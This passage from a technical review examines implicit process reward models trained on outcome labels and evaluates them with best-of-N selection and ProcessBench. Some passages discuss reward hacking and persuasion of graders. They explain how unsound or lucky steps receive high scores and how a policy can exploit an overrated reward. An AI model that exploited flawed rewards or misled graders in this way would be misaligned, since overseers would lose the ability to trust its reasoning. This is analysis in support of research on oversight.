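|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound-sound | +0.511, +0.588 | +1.099 | 0, +0.588 | +0.588 |
| unsound-sound | −1.099, 0 | −1.099 | 0, −1.609 | −1.609 |
| sound-unsound | +0.511, −1.609 | −1.099 | 0, −1.609 | −1.609 |
| unsound-unsound | −1.099, 0 | −1.099 | 0, +0.588 | +0.588 |

Both models score the preferred answer 2.197 (ln 9) above the rejected one, so both give the right ordering a 90% probability and have a DPO loss of 0.105. The training data therefore doesn't favour either model, but on unsound-sound, the early-blame model penalises the faulty first step and the late-blame model penalises the sound second step.

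A further pair could distinguish the two models if it is chosen well. If sound-sound is preferred to sound-unsound, the margin is again ln 9 in both models, so this pair doesn't distinguish them. If sound-sound is preferred to unsound-unsound, the early-blame model has a margin of ln 9 and a loss of 0.105, while the late-blame model has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693. The useful sample is another answer that starts with the same faulty step and continues differently, and it needs only an outcome label.

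*Math-Shepherd* collects such samples by design, generating several continuations from each step. Yuan and colleagues' training data contain eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, all sampled from the start, so most partial answers beyond the opening lines will occur once, with one label. How credit is divided among the steps then depends on what the network carries over from other problems, where similar steps appear alongside different ones.

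Token scores are least determined for wrong answers, and finding errors depends on those scores. If the later text of a wrong answer occurs nowhere else in the data, the answer's negative total could fall on any token in that text, because training can push a token's probability arbitrarily close to zero. Positive credit is more constrained, since a token that is already probable under the reference model cannot receive much.

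When token credits are weakly identified in this way, Gao and colleagues expect them to reflect formatting habits and other accidental correlates of success. They warn that the damage grows if reinforcement learning scores many candidate tokens at every position instead of only the one the policy wrote. The ambiguity comes from limited data, since a complete fit would determine every token score. Gao and colleagues still use the log-ratio itself, but they train its running total against the outcome label at every prefix.

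Whether an ambiguity in the reward matters depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that cannot be detected from a given source of data, and examines whether those changes affect the intended application. The two models in the table are equally good for choosing between sound-sound and unsound-sound, but one of them is useless to a person who wants to know which step is wrong.

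### Three meanings of a step score

"Process information" can mean at least three things: a prediction of whether a partial answer will end correctly, the location of an error, or a judgement of whether a right answer came from sound reasoning or luck. These often go together, but outcome labels provide very different evidence about each.

Outcome labels are well suited to predicting success. At every point in a sampled answer, the rest of the answer is one random continuation by the policy, so the label is an unbiased but very noisy sample of the prefix value there. With enough answers, a model can learn the prefix value. Gao and colleagues tested a model trained on this principle. They cut solutions to 500 competition-style problems at random points, took the five most probable next tokens at each cut, and completed the solution once from each token. The prefix value ranked a successful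 continuation above a failed one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The change in value caused by the single token had almost no correlation with the outcome (0.02). The researchers had expected this, because one token rarely decides a long solution and one completion is a noisy test. Still, it suggests that outcome labels are more informative about how likely a solution is to succeed than about how much a particular token changed that likelihood.

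An error can be located only through its effect on the chance of success, which is an unreliable guide. Suppose that a model in the ticket problem starts trying prices one at a time after step 1. This method is valid but clumsy, and the chance of success falls from 90% to 60%. If the model instead makes a mistake that it corrects four times in five, the chance falls only to 72%, so the valid step gets a worse score than the mistake. On a problem that the policy never solves, the prefix value is 0 throughout, so no error causes a drop.

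Outcome labels are weakest at judging whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose the ticket solution makes the same mistake in step 2 and writes 5c + 5 = 65. Step 3 then reads "Subtracting 15 gives 5c = 50, so c = 10." The two mistakes cancel and the answer is right. A person labelling steps would mark both as incorrect, but the outcome label is "correct", so training raises the probability of the whole text. Even with a perfect estimate of the prefix value, the unjustified subtraction in step 3 would earn the highest score in the solution, because the chance of success falls from 90% to 10% at step 2 and rises to nearly 100% at step 3.

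Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method labels faulty early steps "correct" if the solution recovers later, and they accept this noise to get a training signal at every token.

A model can still learn something about soundness indirectly. Subtracting the wrong number usually leads to a wrong answer, so across many problems the habit would get a low score. That score would reflect how often the habit leads to wrong answers, not whether the step is valid. If an invalid shortcut gives the right answer on every training problem, the outcome data can't show that it is invalid. Preference labels can be more informative about soundness when the people comparing answers also read the working, because the labels then partly reflect their judgement of the reasoning.

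### Redistributing a reward

Reinforcement learning had methods for moving a late reward to earlier steps long before language models, and the theory behind those methods helps explain what an implicit process reward can contribute.

Reward shaping adds rewards along the way to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged if each one equals the value of some function, called a potential, at the new state minus its value at the old one. Without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, may change the best policy. They trace several well-known shaping failures to rewards that lack this form.

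If the only true reward comes at the end, a log-ratio reward equals the change in soft value at every token before the last, so it has the form of potential-based shaping there. But the shaping theorem is not evidence that the step scores are accurate, because it holds for any potential. For example, the potential could be the number of commas written so far, reset to 0 at the end of the answer. The step rewards would then add up to 0 over every answer and favor none of them, but they would not measure the quality of the steps.

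The potential does affect the speed of learning. Brown University (2024) lecture slides give the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the only penalty is for a crash, the learner learns nothing until it crashes. With a potential based on the pole's angle, it can learn early on that tipping is bad. According to the slides, a terrible potential can slow learning down and waste exploration. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values include the potential. Shaping therefore works like starting with prior knowledge, and how much it helps depends on the quality of that knowledge.

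Return redistribution replaces the final reward with smaller ones along the way. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent neural network to predict an episode's total reward from its states and actions. The difference between consecutive predictions becomes the reward for each action. They prove that the best policies stay the same for any redistribution that preserves each episode's total. The ideal redistribution gives each action the change in expected total reward that it causes, so the expected future reward is always 0 and rewards are no longer delayed. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, the method was exponentially faster than several standard ones. Adding it to PPO also raised scores on Atari games, most of all in those with delayed rewards.

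An implicit PRM works almost the same way, with the running total as its prediction. But the theorem requires RUDDER's rewards to add up to the true total, while log-ratio rewards add up to the trained model's estimate, R. Where R is wrong, the theorem does not apply, and a policy trained on these rewards alone can learn to produce answers that R scores too highly.

The guarantee also covers redistributions that carry no information about which steps mattered. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes an earlier method, IRCR, that gives every action in an episode an equal share of the total. These shares add up to the total, as ideal shares would.

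Step scores can still be informative even if they only redistribute the outcome. RUDDER's network is trained only on finished episodes and their totals. It speeds up learning by pooling these episodes, so that a pattern that recurs in many failures is given the blame for them. Similarly, the score of step 2 in one ticket solution can draw on the labels of thousands of other solutions and on algebra the network learned in earlier training. The score can therefore contain information that the solution's own label lacks. Its accuracy depends on how well the network generalises.

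### Step scores and oversight

One reason to supervise the process is that it lets a person object to how a model reached its answer, not only to the answer. Yuan and colleagues mention transparency and interpretability among the advantages of scoring every step. The implications for oversight are inferred from the arguments above, not from experiments.

Step scores learned from outcome labels cannot independently check reasoning, because they measure only its effect on the outcome. If a dishonest or unsound step makes the desired label more likely, an accurate score for that step is positive. With human preference labels, an accurate score would also be positive for a confident false claim that persuades the person comparing the answers. Gao and colleagues consider their method most suitable for tasks with objectively checkable answers. They warn that on other tasks it could worsen the exploitation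 of imperfect rewards, and that wider use would need more care with reward design and human oversight.

Whether a reward model can detect lucky reasoning depends on where its labels come from, not on whether the model is implicit or explicit. *Math-Shepherd* trains an explicit PRM, but its step labels come from checking final answers, so they miss lucky reasoning too. Lightman and colleagues collected labels from people who judged each step, so even a shortcut that always works can get a negative label.

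Implicit rewards could still help human reviewers decide which steps to read first, such as those where the running total drops sharply. But reviewers would also have to read some high-scoring steps, since the wrong subtraction that rescued the ticket solution would be among them.

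## Evidence from choosing among complete answers

Best-of-N selection is an easy way to test a reward model, since it needs only sampled answers and a program that checks them. Yuan and colleagues drew nearly all of their evidence for implicit PRMs from this method.

The training data came from 33,000 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions to each, and a program compared the final answers with the known ones. The same model was also the reference model and the starting point for every implicit PRM. The researchers set beta to 0.05 after experimenting. DPO and NCA used pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, while cross-entropy and KTO used single solutions.

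The test problems were MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Three models generated the candidate answers. In a single attempt, Mistral-7B-Instruct solves 9.6% of the problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 44.6% and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 63.2%, so picking a candidate at random would average 39.1% across the three. N, the number of candidates per problem, was 4, 16 or 64, and an answer's score was its lowest step score. The headline figure for each reward model is its average accuracy over the nine combinations of generator and N.

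Yuan and colleagues trained two rival methods on the same problems and solutions. One was their own version of *Math-Shepherd*, which labels steps by sampling continuations. The other was AutoPSV, which trains a model on outcome labels to predict the value after each step, turns those predictions into step labels, and continues training on them. They also tested six open reward models trained on other data. The table shows the best two, both 8-billion-parameter PRMs from the RLHFlow project.

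| Reward model | Mistral 7B, N = 64 | Llama 8B, N = 64 | Llama 70B, N = 64 | Average of all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
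| *Math-Shepherd*, reimplemented | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV, reimplemented | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| RLHFlow PRM, Mistral data | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow PRM, DeepSeek data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |

The DPO version had the highest average, and it tripled the share of problems solved with the weakest generator. The other four open models (three ORMs and the official *Math-Shepherd* release) averaged between 45.6% and 46.9%.

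KTO is 2.1 points behind the reimplemented *Math-Shepherd* and level with AutoPSV, although the paper says that all the variants outperform the baselines. A single accuracy near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and averaging nine accuracies reduces this error less than usual because they all use the same 500 problems. Cross-entropy's lead over *Math-Shepherd* is only 0.6 points and could easily be chance. DPO's 2.6-point lead is fairly convincing because DPO is ahead of *Math-Shepherd* in eight of the nine settings and level in the other.

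The table also includes no explicit ORM trained on these 33,000 problems, so the gap between the open ORMs and the implicit PRMs could come from the training data, from computing the reward as a log-ratio, or from both.

A perfect reward model would never do worse with more candidates. On the 70-billion-parameter generator, KTO fell from 72.6% at N = 4 to 67.2% at N = 64 and cross-entropy fell from 70.6% to 67.2%, while DPO stayed roughly level, at 71.8% and 72.2%. When most candidates are correct, a larger pool mainly increases the chance that the reward model will overrate a wrong answer and select it.

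Cross-entropy did better, at 49.0%, when the researchers kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for each problem. This fits the limit described earlier, since the log-ratio cannot represent that a problem is easy, and problems don't differ in difficulty when half of the solutions to each are correct. Balancing only the data set as a whole, which leaves easy and hard problems in place, gave 47.8%, slightly worse than no balancing. The differences are small, but most of the gain from balancing each problem came with the strongest generator, where accuracy at N = 64 rose from 67.2% to 72.0%.

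### What the method saves and what it costs

Building the reimplemented *Math-Shepherd* took 38.6 to 38.8 times as much computation as building the cross-entropy implicit PRM, depending on how many solutions per problem the training set contained. The paper's abstract describes this as using "less than 1/38 of the training data", but the ratio is of arithmetic operations, and almost all of the saving comes from not sampling continuations.

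The saving applies only to development. An implicit PRM runs two models over every candidate, so scoring takes twice as long as with an ordinary PRM of the same size. The relative difference is smaller for the whole best-of-N procedure because writing the candidates also takes time. Based on the GPU times that Yuan and colleagues measured, the procedure took 50% longer with an implicit PRM than with an ordinary one when Mistral 7B wrote the answers, 41% longer with Llama 8B and 10% longer with Llama 70B.

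Removing the reference model from a DPO-trained reward model at test time changed accuracy little. With 64 candidates, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 27.8% on Mistral's answers and rose from 72.2% to 73.2% on Llama 70B's. Removing the reference model from both training and testing gave an average accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 50.4% with it. Accuracy on Mistral's answers fell by 3.2 points with 64 candidates, but gains on the two Llama generators offset this loss in the average.

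Their justification is that the theory still holds if the reference model gives every token the same probability, because a constant cancels when answers are compared. But this constant is added for every token, so it cancels only between texts of equal length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and beta at 0.05, a uniform reference adds 0.58 to the score per token, so a step with ten more tokens gains 5.8 from this term. Dropping the reference removes that bonus and leaves the plain log-probability, which can only fall as a step gets longer, so the two scores rank steps quite differently.

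Step scores select among complete answers about equally well with or without the reference model. With it, a step score is an estimated advantage and can be positive or negative. Without it, every step score is zero or negative and measures how predictable the text is to the trained model. Success at selection is therefore not evidence that the scores behave like advantages.

The reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also did surprisingly well by itself. With no reward training on these data, it averaged 45.8% when its own log-probabilities provided the scores. That is 6.7 points better than picking at random, more than half of the DPO version's 11.3-point gain, and slightly better than the KTO version. Meta had already trained this model on human preferences, which may partly explain the result. Much of what looks like a learned process reward was therefore available before any training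 on the outcome labels. The extra training mattered most with the weakest generator. At N = 64, it raised accuracy from 18.4% to 28.8% on Mistral's answers but only from 71.0% to 72.2% on those of Llama 70B.

### Adding step labels and changing the data

If an implicit PRM has already learned which steps are good, step labels should add little. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training their DPO model further on step labels from their version of *Math-Shepherd*, using a variant of KTO that raises the reward of steps labelled good and lowers that of steps labelled bad. The model's nine accuracies average 50.1% after this training, compared with 50.4% before. (The first version of the paper, from December 2024, gives averages of 49.2% and 49.3%, which do not match the nine accuracies beside them.) In the 2025 conference version, Yuan and colleagues still concluded that step labels bring no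 further improvement.

It is easy to read too much into this result. Yuan and colleagues warn that the step labels are noisy and that their training method may not be the best. KTO was also the weakest of their four losses. The loss as printed depends on the absolute value of a step's reward. If a step is labelled good but has a negative reward, minimising that formula makes the reward more negative, the opposite of what the text describes. This may be a misprint, but if the code followed the formula, the experiment was not a fair test of step labels.

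The step labels in this experiment estimate the same prefix value that outcome labels already contain information about. Labels from people who had read each step could have added something new. The experiment also measured only selection among complete answers, so step labels might have helped the model locate the error without changing which answer it chose.

Varying the amount of data gave clearer results. Accuracy generally rose with more problems and more solutions per problem, and the number of solutions mattered more. DPO did poorly with two solutions per problem because many problems yielded no preference pair. Cross-entropy training still gave higher accuracy than single attempts from all three generators, even with only one solution per problem.

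Selection improved even though the training data had only one solution per problem. Such data never contain a second answer that begins like a wrong solution but ends differently, which is the best evidence for telling a faulty step from a sound one. A reward model can therefore learn to choose between answers without the data that would determine its step scores.

Other changes to the data did not help. Adding general instructions from a different data set gave 50.2%, and adding programming problems gave 49.9%, as did replacing half of the solutions with ones from the base version of Llama, which has had no instruction training. Removing solutions that shared long runs of words with others lowered the average to 48.2%, about what the researchers got from training on a similarly reduced amount of data. The drop is therefore not evidence that the removed solutions were especially useful, although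 they are probably the most likely to share a beginning with another solution and so to help locate an error.

### Majority voting

Majority voting samples N answers and returns the most common final result, without needing a reward model. Yuan and colleagues report that the cross-entropy and KTO models did worse than majority voting when used alone to pick the highest-scoring answer.

Combining the two methods worked better. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Suppose 16 attempts at the ticket problem produce the wrong answer, 12 dollars, nine times and the correct answer, 10 dollars, seven times. A majority vote picks 12 dollars. If the reward model gives the wrong solutions an average score of 0.4 and the correct ones 0.6, the totals are 3.6 and 4.2, so the weighted vote picks 10 dollars. Cross-entropy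 and KTO gained the most from this combination. Both then beat the plain majority vote, and cross-entropy became the best of the four losses.

This suggests that the two models' scores are informative but unreliable for any single answer. Adding up the scores of solutions that reach the same result averages out their errors, while picking the single highest score favours answers that were scored too high by mistake. The weighted vote is a good use of a noisy reward, but it tests the scoring of individual steps even less directly, since it combines many solutions with different reasoning into one total.

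### A good judge that solves problems badly

An implicit PRM is still a language model, so it can also be asked to solve problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH-500 before reward training, but only 25.8% after training with DPO, 28.6% with cross-entropy and 35.6% with NCA. KTO was the only method that improved the score, to 46.6%, although it was the worst of the four at selecting answers.

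This result is compatible with the theory that the trained model is the best policy for the reward it defines, because that reward can be wrong. The experiment on routes through a network had already shown that a model's ability to judge answers can differ from its ability to solve problems, and here one improves while the other gets worse.

The drop also affects the step scores. By the definition of the log-ratio reward, the trained model's chance of writing a correct answer equals the reference model's chance multiplied by the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's correct answers. If the chance on some problem falls from 45.2% to 25.8%, the average of exp(R/β) is 0.57 over the correct answers and 1.35 over the wrong ones. Wrong answers then have the higher reward under exponential weighting, even if the model ranks most sampled correct answers above most sampled wrong ones.

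A reward model could be good at selecting answers while its soft values favour wrong ones, if a few wrong answers have enormous rewards. An answer that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts will rarely be among 64 candidates, so it does little harm to selection, but it can still dominate an average of exponentials. By Proposition 3.1, the running total after each step is such an average, so answers that never appear in the test can distort the step scores of those that do. This explanation is an inference from the reported accuracies, which are averages over many problems and may depend on the sampling temperature.

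### A second test on smaller models

In 2026, Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on four Qwen and Llama base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, sampled five answers per problem from it, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each problem that had both. The candidates for best-of-N selection came from the same fine-tuned model. This makes the test easier than that of Yuan and colleagues, who trained on answers from one model and also tested on answers from two others.

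The table gives the average accuracy over MATH-500 and Minerva-Math, another set of quantitative problems, for N of 4, 16 and 64. The DPO and cross-entropy columns are ordinary log-ratio rewards with beta set to 0.05. Gao and colleagues trained their own model, the prefix-trained one, to predict the outcome from every prefix. Q-RM is an explicit reward model that scores each token, and EndoRM takes its token rewards directly from the fine-tuned language model.

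| Base model | Log-ratio, DPO | Log-ratio, cross-entropy | Log-ratio, prefix-trained | Q-RM | EndoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 15.9 |

The ordinary log-ratio rewards are within two points of the explicit model everywhere, and on Qwen3-8B they trail it by 0.6 points. DPO's lead over cross-entropy in the earlier experiments has disappeared, which supports treating it as small. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, the gaps between these methods look larger, up to about five points on the smallest Qwen model. But accuracies there move in steps of 2.5 points, which corresponds to a test of 40 problems, so a five-point gap is about two problems.

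Training on every prefix gains 3.0 points over plain cross-entropy on the smallest Qwen model and 0.1 on the largest. Some of the gain comes from a margin in the loss, which pushes the scores of correct and incorrect answers further apart. Without the margin, the average on Qwen3-0.6B falls from 28.1% to 26.1%, close to DPO's.

The table has no row for a single attempt, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. On Minerva-Math, Qwen3-8B scored between 24.3% and 27.0% with every reward model except EndoRM. Elsewhere in the paper, the same fine-tuned model averages 30.9% on this benchmark without selection, at a temperature of 0.6. The candidates for selection may have come from a higher temperature, which gives more varied and often worse answers, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, selection on this benchmark may have gained nothing over sampling one answer at a lower temperature.

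### Shuffling the step scores

Best-of-N selection can reveal little about individual steps. If the step scores within every candidate in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues were shuffled at random, so that the score of step 2 might land on step 4, each answer's lowest score would stay the same. Selection would therefore pick the same answers, and the accuracy of every implicit PRM would not change. The same would be true if the step scores were added or multiplied, since neither depends on their order.

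In the earlier example, the ticket solution loses to a correct solution because of its lowest score, −0.770, on the last line. It would lose by the same margin if that score were on step 2, where the mistake is, or on step 1, which is correct. The test rewards a model for detecting that something is wrong with the answer, regardless of which step it scores lowest.

Choosing answers by their lowest step score can work even when the step scores contain no information beyond the total. The rule only requires that a wrong answer have at least one step that scores lower than every step of the correct answer. If a reward model divides each total equally among the steps, a wrong four-step answer with a total of −0.8 has a lowest step score of −0.2, and a correct one with a total of +0.4 has a lowest step score of +0.1, so the rule picks the correct answer. A real log-ratio model cannot divide its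 totals this way, as the two-step example showed, but best-of-N selection could not distinguish the two models.

Low accuracy in this test is evidence against the step scores, since a model that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones is unlikely to identify which steps caused the difference. High accuracy does not settle whether the step scores are correct. It would help to score the same answers with the same model in two ways, by the total and by the lowest step. If the lowest step did better, the division into steps must carry some information beyond the total, though that information could still be attached to the wrong steps.

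In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, the versions of a model that were better at choosing correct answers were worse at locating errors. They trained versions of their prefix-trained model that gave more weight to either late or early prefixes. On MATH-500, the late-weighted version of Qwen3-0.6B selected correct answers 46.5% of the time, the evenly weighted one 45.2% and the early-weighted one 43.1%. The order was the same on Llama-3.2-1B, at 15.3%, 14.3% and 14.2%. When the task was to find the first wrong step in a solution, the order reversed on both models.

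## Evidence from finding the wrong step

Best-of-N selection would give the same result if the step scores within each answer were shuffled, so it does not test whether a model can locate an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, and a model has to name that step or report that all steps are correct.

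The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Some models start a new paragraph every line and others hardly ever do, so the researchers removed all line breaks and had another language model divide each solution into steps. Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the researchers dropped the solution unless three annotators agreed. Annotation removed about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark has too few cases on which experts disagree.

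### How the F1 score works

F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names exactly the right step and b is the share of fault-free solutions that it passes. F1 is low if either accuracy is low. A model that never finds a fault has accuracies of 0% and 100%, so its F1 is 0%, while a model with 30% and 90% has an F1 of 45%. The main reported figure is usually the average F1 across the four problem sets.

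On eight-step solutions, a guesser who marks a quarter of them correct and picks a random step as the error in the rest gets an F1 of about 14. At the upper end, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in December 2024 when prompted to check each paragraph. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5, and the released *Math-Shepherd* model scored 31.5.

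A PRM marks the first step that scores below a threshold as the wrong one. If no step scores below it, the PRM marks the solution as correct. The choice of threshold can therefore change the result a lot.

### Log-ratio rewards on ProcessBench

Gao and colleagues ran the benchmark on the reward models from their best-of-N comparison. The table shows the average F1.

| Base model | Log-ratio, DPO | Log-ratio, cross-entropy | Log-ratio, prefix-trained | Q-RM | EndoRM |
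|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 28.8 |

In best-of-N selection, the two ordinary log-ratio rewards stayed within two points of Q-RM, the explicit model. At finding the wrong step, they trail it by 10 to 13 points on the smallest Qwen model, 6 to 8 on the larger Llama model and about 3 on Qwen3-8B, but match it on the smallest Llama model. Q-RM also learns from pairs of whole answers, so step labels can't explain the gap.

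EndoRM learns nothing from outcome labels, yet on the two smallest models it finds errors better than both ordinary log-ratio rewards. Outcome training had still made these models better at choosing answers, by four to five points on Qwen3-0.6B. On Qwen3-8B, the log-ratio rewards find errors better than EndoRM, by more than 11 points. The step scores of a log-ratio reward therefore locate errors well above chance if the model is large enough, which agrees with the idea that credit depends on what the network can generalise.

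Gao and colleagues attribute the weak results to a change of format. Their reward models trained on answers from a policy that had learned to organise its reasoning under tags such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, whereas the ProcessBench solutions are plain paragraphs by other models. A reward model that had learned to assign credit based on the tags would still rank tagged answers, which is all that best-of-N selection required, but would do poorly on solutions without tags.

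This is plausible, but the experiment changed the task and the format together, so log-ratio rewards might do just as badly at finding errors in tagged answers. Testing that would require marking the wrong steps in a few hundred of the policy's own solutions, and Gao and colleagues report no such test.

### One step or the whole prefix

A log-ratio reward can be used to judge a step in two ways. Yuan and colleagues' code sums the reward over all tokens up to the end of the step, applies σ, and treats the result as the probability that the step is correct. Gao and colleagues sum only the current step's tokens. On Qwen3-0.6B, summing only the current step raised the F1 of the DPO reward from 23.2 to 27.8, that of the cross-entropy reward from 23.8 to 25.4, and that of the prefix-trained model from 32.1 to 39.1. The table above uses the better variant.

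The theory predicts the direction of this change. The running total estimates the soft value of everything written so far, so a strong opening can hide a later mistake. The step's own sum estimates how much that step changed the value. If the step scores reflected only a general impression of the answer, there would be little reason for the step's own sum to locate errors better than the running total.

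There is no standard rule, however. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested an implicit PRM built on Llama-3.1-8B, among other outcome-trained models, and chose among several rules: the difference between the scores at the ends of consecutive steps, the same difference after a σ transformation, and the ratio of the transformed scores. An implicit PRM's F1 score therefore depends on both the reward model and the rule.

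Models with similar F1 scores can also fail in different ways. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both accuracies for EurusPRM, a pair of released reward models that it credits to Yuan and colleagues. The first release has an average F1 of 31.2, almost the same as *Math-Shepherd* at 31.5. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, *Math-Shepherd* passes 91.7% of the fault-free solutions and locates 32.4% of the errors, while the first EurusPRM release passes only 42.0% and locates 46.9%.

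The earlier mathematics suggests a possible reason. Text written by the reference model gets slightly negative log-ratio rewards on average even when it has no errors, so a threshold at zero would flag many correct steps. But the figures are weaker evidence about outcome labels than they look, because the sources disagree on how the models were trained. *SCAN* (2025) lists both releases as implicit, while Sun and colleagues mark them as trained with step labels.

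### Training on every prefix

Gao and colleagues address the weakly identified token credits by training the running total itself. Their implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) keeps the log-ratio but trains it with a different objective.

1. Sample answers from the policy and check the final results, as before.
2. Give every prefix of an answer that answer's outcome label. The label serves as a one-sample estimate of the prefix value, not as a verdict on the steps.
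3. Compute the running total Qₜ after each token and divide it by the number of tokens, v̄ₜ = Qₜ / t. Running totals grow with length, and without this division long prefixes would dominate.
4. Compare v̄ₜ with a margin m. For a prefix of a correct answer the loss is −log σ(v̄ₜ − m), and for a prefix of an incorrect one it is −log(1 − σ(v̄ₜ + m)). The loss of an answer is the average over its tokens.
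5. To score a step, subtract the running total before the step from the one after it.

With a margin of 5, a prefix with v̄ₜ = 0 has a loss of 5.007 whichever label it has. For a prefix from a correct answer, the loss falls to 0.693 at v̄ₜ = 5 and 0.007 at v̄ₜ = 10. Because of the margin, and because the training data contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Gao and colleagues do not regard σ(v̄ₜ) as a calibrated probability of success.

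The last two steps of the recipe don't quite match, because training shapes the average per token but the step score is a difference between totals. Suppose the ticket solution has 20 tokens per step, and v̄ₜ, with no margin, has learned exactly the log-odds of success: 2.20 after step 1 (90%), −2.20 after step 2 (10%) and −4.60 after step 3 (1%). Multiplying these by 20, 40 and 60 tokens gives running totals of +44, −88 and −276, so the step scores are +44, −132 and −188.

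Step 2 is correctly the first with a negative score. But step 3 scores even lower, although it lowered the solution's chance of success by only nine percentage points. Had the chance stayed at 10% throughout step 3, the step would still have scored −44, because the solution was already probably going to fail. In general, the score of a step is its length times the log-odds before it, plus the change in log-odds times the number of tokens so far. The score therefore combines the solution's chance of success before the step with the step's effect on that chance. This suits ProcessBench, where only the first bad step counts. But the score is not the advantage, and a policy trained on it would be penalized for sound steps after an error.

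A real model can't match this ideal's positive scores. If the reference model writes a sound first step 70% of the time, the ceiling on log-ratio rewards described earlier caps that step's average score at 3.6 with the beta of 10 that Gao and colleagues used, far below +44. Penalties have no such limit, so most of what IPVRM can learn about fresh text must appear as low scores for prefixes that tend to fail.

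### What prefix training gains

IPVRM scored 39.1 on Qwen3-0.6B and 45.6 on Qwen3-8B. It beat the cross-entropy reward by 13.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B, 3.4 on Qwen3-8B, and 6.1 and 8.3 on the two Llama models. These gains are large compared with the sampling error of about one point in the average. IPVRM also led Q-RM on three of the four models, but only by 0.3 to 0.9 points, which is within that error.

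The gain is uneven across the problem sets. On Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM's F1 on GSM8K rose from 30.3 to 52.8, but Q-RM still scored higher on the two Olympiad-level sets. On Qwen3-8B, the score on MATH was 47.8 with both losses.

Most of the improvement does not depend on the margin. With the margin at 0, the F1 on Qwen3-0.6B was 37.0, 11.6 points above the cross-entropy reward. IPVRM also differs from its predecessor in labelling every prefix, dividing by length and using a beta of 10 instead of 0.05, and no reported run separates their effects. Only the prefix labelling has a theory behind it, and it would be useful to know whether it accounts for the improvement.

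The early- and late-weighted variants from the best-of-N experiments give some evidence about which prefixes matter. On Qwen3-0.6B, the early-weighted variant scored 40.1 on ProcessBench, the evenly weighted one 39.1, and the late-weighted one 37.2. On Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were, in the same order, 35.3, 34.0, and 32.4. In best-of-N selection, the order was reversed.

The two results make sense together. A late prefix contains nearly the whole solution, often including the answer, so a model trained to judge it learns to recognise finished solutions that look right. An early prefix has no answer, so the model has to judge the steps. Early weighting also suits ProcessBench, where a large share of the errors fall in the first few steps. The differences are only one to three points, and the early-weighted Qwen model was the worst of the three on GSM8K, so this is only a tendency. Still, it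 is a reason not to choose a reward model by its best-of-N accuracy if the purpose is to find errors.

### A test of single tokens

ProcessBench tests token scores summed over whole steps, but reinforcement learning often uses the individual scores. Gao and colleagues' experiment with cut-off solutions, described earlier, checked the individual scores using IPVRM on Qwen3-0.6B. It had 2,500 candidate tokens, five for each solution, and one completion from each token.

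The prefix score ranked successes above failures 64% of the time. The one-token signal, which is the change in the running total from the candidate token alone, had a correlation of 0.0226 with the result.

The first figure depends less on individual tokens than it seems to, because five candidates at the same cut share everything but their last token. Nearly all the variation in the prefix score therefore comes from differences between problems and between the solutions so far. Some of the lead over guessing may come only from recognising hard problems.

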